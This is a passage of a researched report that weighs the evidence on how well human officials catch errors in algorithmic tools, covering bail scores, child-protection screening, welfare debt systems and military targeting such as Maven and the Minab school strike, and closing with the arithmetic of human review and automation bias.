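The score prevents 20 mistakes whatever *T* is. In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's mistakes with and without the score.

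The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results for that comparison. They still found that following every recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. They also found that a large language model in the judge's place would have made worse decisions.

Whether the score or the judge is preferable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to predict a no-show. For violent crime, the judge was preferable even if needless cash bail is only about a third as bad as failing to predict an offence.

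This analysis covers only interim data on one judge's decisions. The final report, which *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises for the county, uses the full data. Without waiting for results, the county planned to print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). It does not appear to have withdrawn the score since.

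### Judges who overrode a score

In another American court, most judges did worse than the score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. A report gave the judge two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of those to detain, and 18% overall.

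A judge may override the software because she wants to release more people, even if she agrees with its ranking of who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at her own release rate. If she released 83% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 83% with the lowest scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

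But some of the defendants with low scores were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. To estimate them, the researchers relied on the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Suppose that among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see 16% misconduct, and judges who release 90% see 18%. If the trend continues, releasing everyone below that score would lead to about 20% misconduct. This estimate depends on the trend continuing, but it is far more informative than assuming the best or worst about every detained person, which would put the share of judges who did worse than the score anywhere from 0% to 98%.

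Angelova and colleagues estimate that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the score at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the score, and the rest, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random.

The results from Dane County and this city conflict less than they seem to. Dane County's score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%, so the score did badly partly because its cut-off was stricter. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed the effect of the cut-off and tested only how well the score ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County comparison also tested the judgement built into the score's recommendations. A court could therefore find that a score ranks defendants better than its judges do and still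 be right to reject many of its recommendations.

### What the better judges did differently

The judges who beat the score had similar years of experience and political affiliations to the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the score about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. The difference in their results seems to come from how they used information the score left out.

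All the judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which rarely lasted even five minutes. Besides the factors in the score, the report described the charges and the defendant's housing, and sometimes included a pretrial officer's note, for example about signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they gave far more to demographic factors such as race. Court records show that the weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, a weak predictor, and too little on the officer's warnings, which predict more.

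The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After a hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they were much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. Misconduct didn't measurably fall as a result.

The estimates for individual judges are too uncertain to identify the best ones reliably, so a court could not use them to let only the best judges override the score. The city suspended the tool in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the interviews it relied on.

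The risk of blame may also affect whether judges follow a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in defendants' misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for judges, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

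### Screeners who caught a computing error

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has used county records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will enter foster care or be the subject of another report. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", though the worker can close the case without one if a supervisor approves.

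For some time after the launch, a fault made database queries return zeros instead of real values, so some scores were wrong. This was a rare chance to see what officials do when software is wrong, since nobody could ethically plant such errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score each worker saw with the score the model should have produced.

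Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, so they overrode the software in about a third of them. They investigated only 57% of the cases that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have been mandatory about equally often, whatever score they saw.

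De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Workers could still open the original records, which held the correct information, and had time to read them. They had also learned the job before the software arrived. New staff who have always had a score might not do as well, and the study couldn't test that.

The workers still investigated more than half of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory. A score counts as "wrong" here only if the model miscalculated it. Even a correctly calculated score can be a poor prediction, and the study shows much less about whether workers caught those errors. After the launch, the share of investigations that ended with the county opening a case rose from 18% to 21%, which suggests better targeting. But the county has no such result for the families it never visited. It has since fixed the fault and moved to newer versions of the tool.

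### Two trials in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of the families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The software did not recommend whether to investigate, so there is no override rate. The teams wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

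Grimon and Mills avoided much of the missing-outcomes problem by measuring harm with hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Children in the group with the score had 29% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.15 per child instead of 0.21. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about a 6% reduction to about a 51% reduction. The main hospital results cover only the 3,431 children referred in the trial's first year. The researchers had not planned this restriction in advance, but they report similar results for the full sample.

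The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the children with high scores, but the score seems to have changed what they discussed. It summarised the family's history with the agency but left out the new allegation, so the teams paid more attention to the allegation, the other children in the home and which adult had custody. The gains were greatest in complicated cases.

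Grimon and Mills also estimated how the score would have performed alone. In the January 2025 version of their paper, the teams compared well with the score, but the estimates were imprecise. In the August revision, they wrote that the teams had outperformed it. If so, this is synergy in a real government office, though the trial had no group in which the score decided alone. When the trial ended, the county made the tool available for all calls.

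A Pennsylvania trial also had good results, apparently for a different reason. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a score on 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged foster care or family services for more of the highest-risk children, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital records because they depend on somebody noticing the harm and reporting it.

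### Police and job centres that rarely changed the result

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire about matters such as threats and weapons. The software then sets a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide. Officers could raise the level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish research group, reported in a 2022 audit that officers left the level unchanged in about 95% of cases.

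*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a judicial review had examined the killings of 98 women in the system, 55 of whom the software had rated at negligible or low risk. The number is alarming, but calculating the system's error rate also requires knowing how many women received each rating. If nine in ten had been rated at negligible or low risk, the others would still have been about seven times as likely to be killed. A high rating can also look mistaken when police prevented the attack. No randomised trial appears to have compared officers with and without the software. Spain still uses the system, in a revised version introduced in 2025.

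Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014. Software scored a person's answers to 24 questions, and the profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile could get very little. A clerk could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group. The foundation reported that clerks had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the computer was objective. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the system, and the government ended the profiling in 2019.

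A very low override rate is suspicious, though it may only mean that the software is accurate. The override rate can also leave out some interventions. If a Polish clerk repeated a question until the answers produced the profile she wanted, the records would show no override.

Dane County's trial suggests a better test. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen them, compared with an override rate of 24.5% when the judge had. A job centre could make a similar comparison by having clerks choose profiles for a random sample of people before seeing the software's results. If the clerks disagreed with the software in 20 cases out of 100 but normally changed only one, something other than their own opinion would be deciding the other 19.

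### Debts that nobody checked in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used the Robodebt scheme to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The benefit depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals. So the software divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the earnings for every fortnight.

If a man earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the six months he was unemployed, the software would assume he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. It could then bill him for benefits he had been entitled to. Officials had previously tended to check such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the person had to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with records several years old.

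In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a settlement over Australia's Robodebt scheme found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in July 2023. To catch the error, an official would have had to use payslips or bank records to check what the person earned each fortnight, because repeating the calculation would have produced the same wrong debt.

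Somebody also had to check whether the method was legal. The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that it was not. This was a question for ministers and senior officials, because a caseworker who corrected one debt would not have changed the rule for everyone else.

### Dutch officials who had no room to be fair

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to pick out applications for officials to check by hand. The model took into account whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, which the country's data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked the riskiest applications received no information about why the model had flagged them. Without that information, an official couldn't tell whether the reason was a suspicious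 invoice or the applicant's nationality.

The worst harm came from what the authority did after a check. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they hadn't paid a small part of their share, or couldn't prove they had paid it, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A parent who was €500 short might owe €10,000. The authority also treated groups of parents as suspected fraudsters because they used the same childcare agency.

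A parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament for writing a harsh law, the courts for upholding the harsh reading of it, and the officials who applied it. The tax authority stopped using the risk model in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021.

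According to the committee, someone should have looked at each parent's circumstances. That would have meant checking whether the parent, and not just the agency she used, had done anything wrong, whether any mistake was honest, and whether the repayment was out of proportion to it. After these checks, a Dutch official could still have believed that the law required full repayment.

The failures therefore need different remedies. Robodebt's error was mostly factual, and an official with a payslip could have corrected it. In the Netherlands, the amount a parent had failed to pay might be accurate, but the process lacked a judgement about what should follow from it. Another reviewer would have achieved little unless they could see the reasons for the suspicion and had the power to reduce the debt.

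### Useful and harmful overrides

How often officials override software is a poor guide to whether they improve its decisions:

| Tool | How often officials decided against it | Evidence about those decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County bail score | 24.5% | Seeing the score didn't significantly change the judge's accuracy |
| Mid-Atlantic bail score | 18% | 90% of judges did worse than the score |
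| Allegheny "mandatory" label | 34%, or 43% where a fault caused the label | Workers caught some of the faulty scores |
| VioGén | About 5%, only to raise the risk level | No comparison with officers working alone |
| Polish job profiles | Under 1% | No comparison with clerks working alone |

Extra information is the best-supported explanation for useful overrides. Allegheny's workers could look up the correct records, and Colorado's teams had the new allegation, which the score left out by design. But in the mid-Atlantic court, all the judges received extra information and most used it badly. Officials also have to know which facts are predictive. An agency could help by studying past overrides and telling staff, for instance, that an out-of-state address is a poor reason to jail someone.

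The evidence about time is less direct, because none of these studies tested the effect of giving some officials more time than others. Colorado's teams discussed each family until they all agreed, while Polish clerks reportedly had no time for a closer look. The better mid-Atlantic judges, though, worked in the same hurried system as their colleagues. Extra time probably helps most when officials can look something up, such as a payslip.

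These officials most clearly lack feedback on their decisions. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but rarely about the many who come back to court without trouble. She never learns whether someone she jailed would have behaved well. So most of the mistakes she hears about are mistakes of leniency, and learning from them would make her harsher but not necessarily more accurate. Child-protection workers have the opposite gap. They may learn what an investigator found, but they often hear nothing more about a family they decided not to visit.

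Courts could show each judge how her results compare with the score's at the same release rate, but a single judge has too few cases for the comparison to be reliable. The mid-Atlantic judges each had about 610 cases over more than three years and released about 500 defendants. With misconduct at around 16%, chance could easily move a judge's rate by three points in either direction, more than the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the score. Feedback on each kind of override, pooled across all the judges, would be more reliable. It could show, for example, what usually happens when judges release people whom the score rates as high-risk but who have a place in drug treatment.

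## How teams have performed in war and intelligence

Researchers can compare thousands of court records, but armed forces release very few records, so most of what outsiders know about military teams comes from inquiries into disasters. An inquiry can show in detail how a team failed, but not how often teams fail, because nobody holds an inquiry when a team decides correctly, such as when a crew lets an airliner pass.

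### A crew that misread correct data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and its route brought it towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

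The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles, correctly recorded a plane climbing past 12,000 feet and transmitting a civil identification code. But the crew reported an F-14 fighter. One operator thought he had also seen a military code. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty believed his equipment was still set to query aircraft at the airport, where it may have picked up a military plane on the ground. Another sailor checked the timetable of civil flights but missed flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late.

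Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The large screen in front of him showed the aircraft's position and heading, but not its altitude. Crew members could read the altitude as a number on a small display, but had to compare successive readings to tell whether the plane was climbing. In the last minute or so, Rogers heard that it was descending towards the ship. The pilots hadn't answered the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that an airliner couldn't receive.

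Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress and the expectation of an attack may have led the crew to distort the data without realising it. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had placed F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and a year earlier 37 sailors had died on the frigate USS *Stark*, which hadn't fired at an approaching Iraqi jet. David Carlson, the captain of another American ship nearby, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

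Rogers was in the loop and had the authority to hold fire. But the correct altitude was on a display he wasn't looking at, and the people who reported it to him had misread it. Fogarty's recommendations included a better way of showing altitude.

### Crews that trusted a wrong classification

The opposite error occurred on 23 March 2003, when a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its descent fitted the stored profile of one. The battery queried the jet's identification equipment and received no reply, probably because the equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading for them and fired, killing both airmen.

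The British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were too broad for the ones Iraq might have had. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

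On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a false track of a ballistic missile appeared on the unit's screens. An officer ordered the launchers from "standby" to "ready" to prepare to fire. The people on duty thought the unit would not fire until they told it to, but the system was in automatic mode and could fire by itself once the launchers were ready.

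A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's heavily automatic procedures suited a war with many incoming missiles. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. It would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. This example shows why an operator who had seen the system perform well on test targets could trust it too much when many friendly aircraft were flying.

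Trusting the machine's data more would have saved flight 655, whereas trusting its classification less would have saved the Tornado. Neither crew could tell from its own screens whether it was trusting the machine too little or too much. A second, separate source of information would have helped both. Those aboard Carlson's ship had reached a different conclusion about flight 655, and the Patriot battery should have had a link to headquarters but did not.

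### Maven's staffing figures

The best-known claim about what newer teams achieve concerns the Maven Smart System. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers and software developers practised finding targets, checking that they were lawful, ranking them and assigning them to units. In the later stages, the units fired live rounds at practice targets.

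The comparison between a team of 20 using Maven and the 2,000 people who did similar work in Iraq in 2003 comes from these exercises. The 2003 targeting cell is a demanding benchmark, because many officers consider it the most efficient in American history. But it worked in a real war, against an enemy that was hiding and shooting back. The comparison also measures only how much targeting work a given staff completes. Probasco was studying how the army built the software, and her account of the reduction in staff gives no rate of wrongly identified targets.

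Other figures also measure speed or volume rather than accuracy. An officer told C4ISRNET that passing a target through the system now takes less than a minute. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* states that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. If 2% of target records were wrong under both the old and new processes, a tenfold increase in strikes would raise the number of wrong targets from two a day to 20. Keeping that number at two would require cutting the error rate to 0.2%.

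The few public accuracy figures are old. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The models have probably improved since. The data don't include the accuracy of analysts using Maven, so they can't show whether the team is more accurate than an analyst working alone.

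Users can sometimes notice such weaknesses. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had seen an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. They were well placed to do this because the army tested new versions in exercises every 90 days. Wood wants handlers to have similarly long experience with a system.

Ukrainian experience suggests that the type of target also matters. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets at the front because the enemy camouflages them. He thought it worked better in large offensives against targets in the open. His company leaves the final strike decision to an operator.

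### Claims about Israel's systems in Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's target-recommendation systems comes from anonymous officers and the military's replies to them. In November 2023 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack. His April 2024 article described another, Lavender, which he said scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

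Abraham based the Lavender article on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the article, after a check of several hundred cases found the system right about 90% of the time, officers treated its output almost as an order. Another program signalled when a marked man had entered his family's home, and commanders allowed strikes on a junior militant even when they expected 15 or 20 civilians to die.

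The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Both accounts could describe the same software. A database that combines several signs of membership and ranks people by the result is making a prediction, whatever its owner calls it. But the military's denial that human review was a rubber stamp contradicts what the officers said, and no published record shows which is right. The officers may have generalised from one unit or one period, and the military's description of its rules is poor evidence of how long people spent following them.

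If the officers' figures are right, one person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An error rate of 10% across the list would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, though being marked did not always lead to a strike. Deciding who counted as a Hamas operative was also a judgement, although the reported check of a sample treats membership as a matter of fact. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of people on the list depended on where commanders set the threshold.

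### What is established about the school in Minab

The American strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 was a different kind of failure, because nobody was under attack and the building had been there for years. A *Washington Post* analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 and that its play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had a website. Anyone who looked for recent information about the site could have learned that a school was there.

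The bombing of Iran began at 9.45 that morning. A resident told Amnesty International that at about ten o'clock school staff started calling parents to collect their children (*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). The provincial governor said the missiles hit the school at 10.45. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, below some early counts of more than 170.

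Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the guided weapons that hit the school had landed where they were aimed. The error was therefore in the choice of target. In a preliminary finding that supports this, the military said Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had set the target's coordinates using outdated records from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the United States had opened a formal investigation, which would interview planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre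 of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published them by early December.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike, on the town of Lamerd. The finding isn't binding, and it concerns American responsibility rather than the role of software.

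### What officials allege about the process

All further detail comes from officials who spoke anonymously about the unpublished inquiry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* retells a Bloomberg account in which an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so nobody corrected the target's record.

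Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that intelligence officers are expected to check old Defense Intelligence Agency data against newer imagery. This check should have provided another chance to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the targeting platform contained alerts prompting this check, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency".

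Bloomberg's sources gave a different emphasis, saying that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the summary in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame.

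In CNN's version, the software gave a correct warning and people disregarded it, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded correct data. In Bloomberg's, people took the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong, which is closer to the Patriot crews' mistake. Both versions could be true if the platform flagged records only for being old, while staff assumed it would also detect contradictions such as a playground inside a naval base. But the two mistakes call for different remedies, because more warnings would do little for people who already ignore them.

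Accounts conflict more sharply over AI's role in choosing the target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the school site. The retired general David Petraeus gave his opinion that a person had made the final decision. Former officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who had kept outdated data in the system.

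"Recommended" may also mean only that the software took the site from a list of military bases and ranked it highly, in which case the mistake was already in the list. Claude's role is also unclear. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by importance within Maven and drafts legal justifications for strikes, while Oman Observer says that it doesn't directly create targets. Neither report shows what Claude did with this site, if anything.

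Several facts that would settle the dispute are still missing from public accounts: which officer approved the target, how long that officer spent on it, whether an alert appeared for this building, who dismissed any alert, and whether the officer could see how old the record was.

### A shortage of time that leaders created

The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot battery had only minutes to decide because they thought they were about to be hit. In Minab, the United States chose when to attack, and the target was a fixed building. Bloomberg's sources said the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had cut the time to finalise targets.

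Even so, a thorough check may have been feasible. If comparing one fixed site with recent imagery takes half an hour, 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in ten hours. The half-hour is a guess, and some sites would take far longer. But planners could have done much of the work weeks earlier, since most military bases don't move.

Staff cuts may have made checking harder. Military Times cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection by about 90% and Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also mentioned such cuts. The unpublished report might also show whether anybody in those posts would have reviewed this target.

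Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir has built tools that recheck the evidence behind a target for inconsistencies. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg, in the report NDTV republished, that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. Such a check might well have flagged this school. Nobody has yet published how many errors the new tools catch or how many false alarms they raise.

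### The testimony about approval buttons

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. According to Oliverio, witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI. An officer who approves the top-ranked option after only a glance formally takes part in the decision but exercises almost no judgement.

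The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. The official list includes nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the commission heard little about how officers use Maven. The witnesses made arguments about what approval can prove but gave no measurements of how often it fails. The hearing record also includes Abraham's article on Lavender, which contains the closest thing to a measurement, one officer's estimate of 20 seconds.

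The argument is sound, as the Minab strike illustrates. If the inquiry finds that an officer approved the strike at 10.30 after reading the target's file, that would confirm the Pentagon's statement that a human is always in the loop. But it would also be consistent with every account of the failure so far, including the one in which software ranked the site and staff approved it with little scrutiny.

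Oliverio also reports that the military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting. This is a more serious problem than secrecy, because an inquiry can't recover information that nobody recorded. If the system doesn't save the ranking an officer saw, investigators have to rely on the officer's memory of one screen among hundreds.

### Software and intelligence analysts

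Intelligence analysts usually produce assessments, such as whether a building is still a barracks or whether a government is preparing to attack. Errors in these assessments can stay hidden for years. In *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) examined the use of machine learning in this work, focusing mainly on what analysts need to know about a system before they can trust it appropriately. The study is useful to software designers, but it doesn't establish whether analysts who use the software reach more accurate conclusions.

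CETaS followed it in 2024 with a study of how to explain AI-assisted intelligence to the senior officials who act on it. These officials are one step further from the evidence than the analysts. An analyst may know that a model performs badly on a certain kind of image, but a minister who reads "probably a missile site" in a summary can't tell whether the doubt comes from the photograph, the model or the analyst.

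No public evaluation appears to compare working analysts' accuracy with and without current AI tools. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition came close, but it used volunteers and simple statistical models. Its questions were also resolved within months, while those analysts face often take longer.

An American test from 2021 shows the danger of including a system's confidence rating in an assessment without checking it. Military Times quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, describing an experimental targeting system as "confidently wrong". He said it was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. A calibrated system reporting that confidence would make ten errors in 100 detections. This one made about 75, and a commander who required 85% confidence before acting would have accepted all of them.

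Simpson blamed the training data. The system is five years old and never became standard equipment, so its score can't be used to judge current models. But the Air Force learned of the fault only because it tested the system where somebody could find out the right answers. In a war, an analyst may have no way to check a detection except by sending another aircraft to look.

The reported events before Minab point to a different way that human-machine teams can fail. An analyst had apparently made the correct observation in 2019 without AI, and better image recognition would have added little. The failure was in the connection between the analyst's note and the database that fed everyone else's screens. A laboratory study of one analyst and one tool would have missed this failure, because the two would have worked well together.

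### The performance data that governments keep to themselves

Governments readily publish how many targets they have struck and how fast. For the targeting systems described here, no government appears to publish regular figures on any of the following:

- how often the software, analysts alone, and analysts using the software each misidentify a target, by type of target and by weather
- how long officers spend on each recommendation, and what share they reject
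- how often staff dismiss a warning about old intelligence, and how often the warning was right
- how many strikes that killed civilians by mistake involved a target that software had found or ranked

Some secrecy is reasonable. An enemy who learned that a detector fails in snow would move in snow, and one who knew which vehicles it confuses could disguise its own. This is a much stronger reason to withhold detailed error rates than to withhold the share of recommendations that officers reject, from which an enemy would learn very little. Armed forces could also give the sensitive figures to legislators in private, as they do with other classified information.

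Even with complete figures, a low rejection rate would be as ambiguous as it was in Poland's job centres. After a strike, the wreckage may not show who was inside, and the unit that attacked has little desire to find out that it was wrong. To measure its error rate reliably, a force would have to plant known mistakes in exercises or have a separate team investigate a random sample of real strikes.

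In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the Minab school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target. The Pentagon can answer the second question from a log of approvals only if the log records what the person checked.

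## How human review fails and what makes it work

A log of approvals can show that somebody checked the software's output, but not whether checking improved the decisions. That depends on how many of the software's errors the reviewer catches and how many of its correct answers she overturns.

### The arithmetic of review

Let *m* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *k* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *o* the share of correct outputs that she overturns. The error rate after review is

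*m* − *mk* + (1 − *m*)*o*.

Suppose benefits software gets 5% of claims wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors but overturns 3% of the correct decisions. She removes 2 percentage points of error and adds 2.85, so her review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct decisions lowers it from 5% to 2.45%.

The first reviewer does harm, even though she doesn't seem especially careless, because the software produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. She has far more chances to spoil a correct decision than to fix a wrong one. With software that is 95% accurate, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. If the software is 99% accurate, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who reduces errors now can therefore start adding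 to them when the agency upgrades its software, even if she works in the same way.

Some errors do more harm than others, though. If the software's mistakes are mostly wrongful refusals and the reviewer's are mostly wrongful payments, each mistake she leaves in place might do three times as much harm as each one she adds. In that case, even the first reviewer reduces total harm by about a fifth.

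Time limits what any reviewer can catch. Someone who reviews 200 claims in an eight-hour shift without breaks has 144 seconds for each, which isn't enough to read several hundred pages of medical records. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely too much on decision support.

A reviewer might do better with fewer claims. In an invented example, software processes 200 claims and gets ten wrong, and its confidence scores pick out 40 doubtful claims that include seven of the ten errors. A reviewer who checks only those 40 can spend 12 minutes on each. If that lets her catch 80% of the errors she sees and overturn only 1% of the correct outputs, about five errors remain, compared with about 12 when a reviewer hurries through all 200. Three of the remaining errors would be in claims that nobody checked.

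### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person may follow wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado, or may fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Experiments mostly test the first kind.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified military task. Participants used features such as an aircraft's tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds they faced ten harder ones, with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

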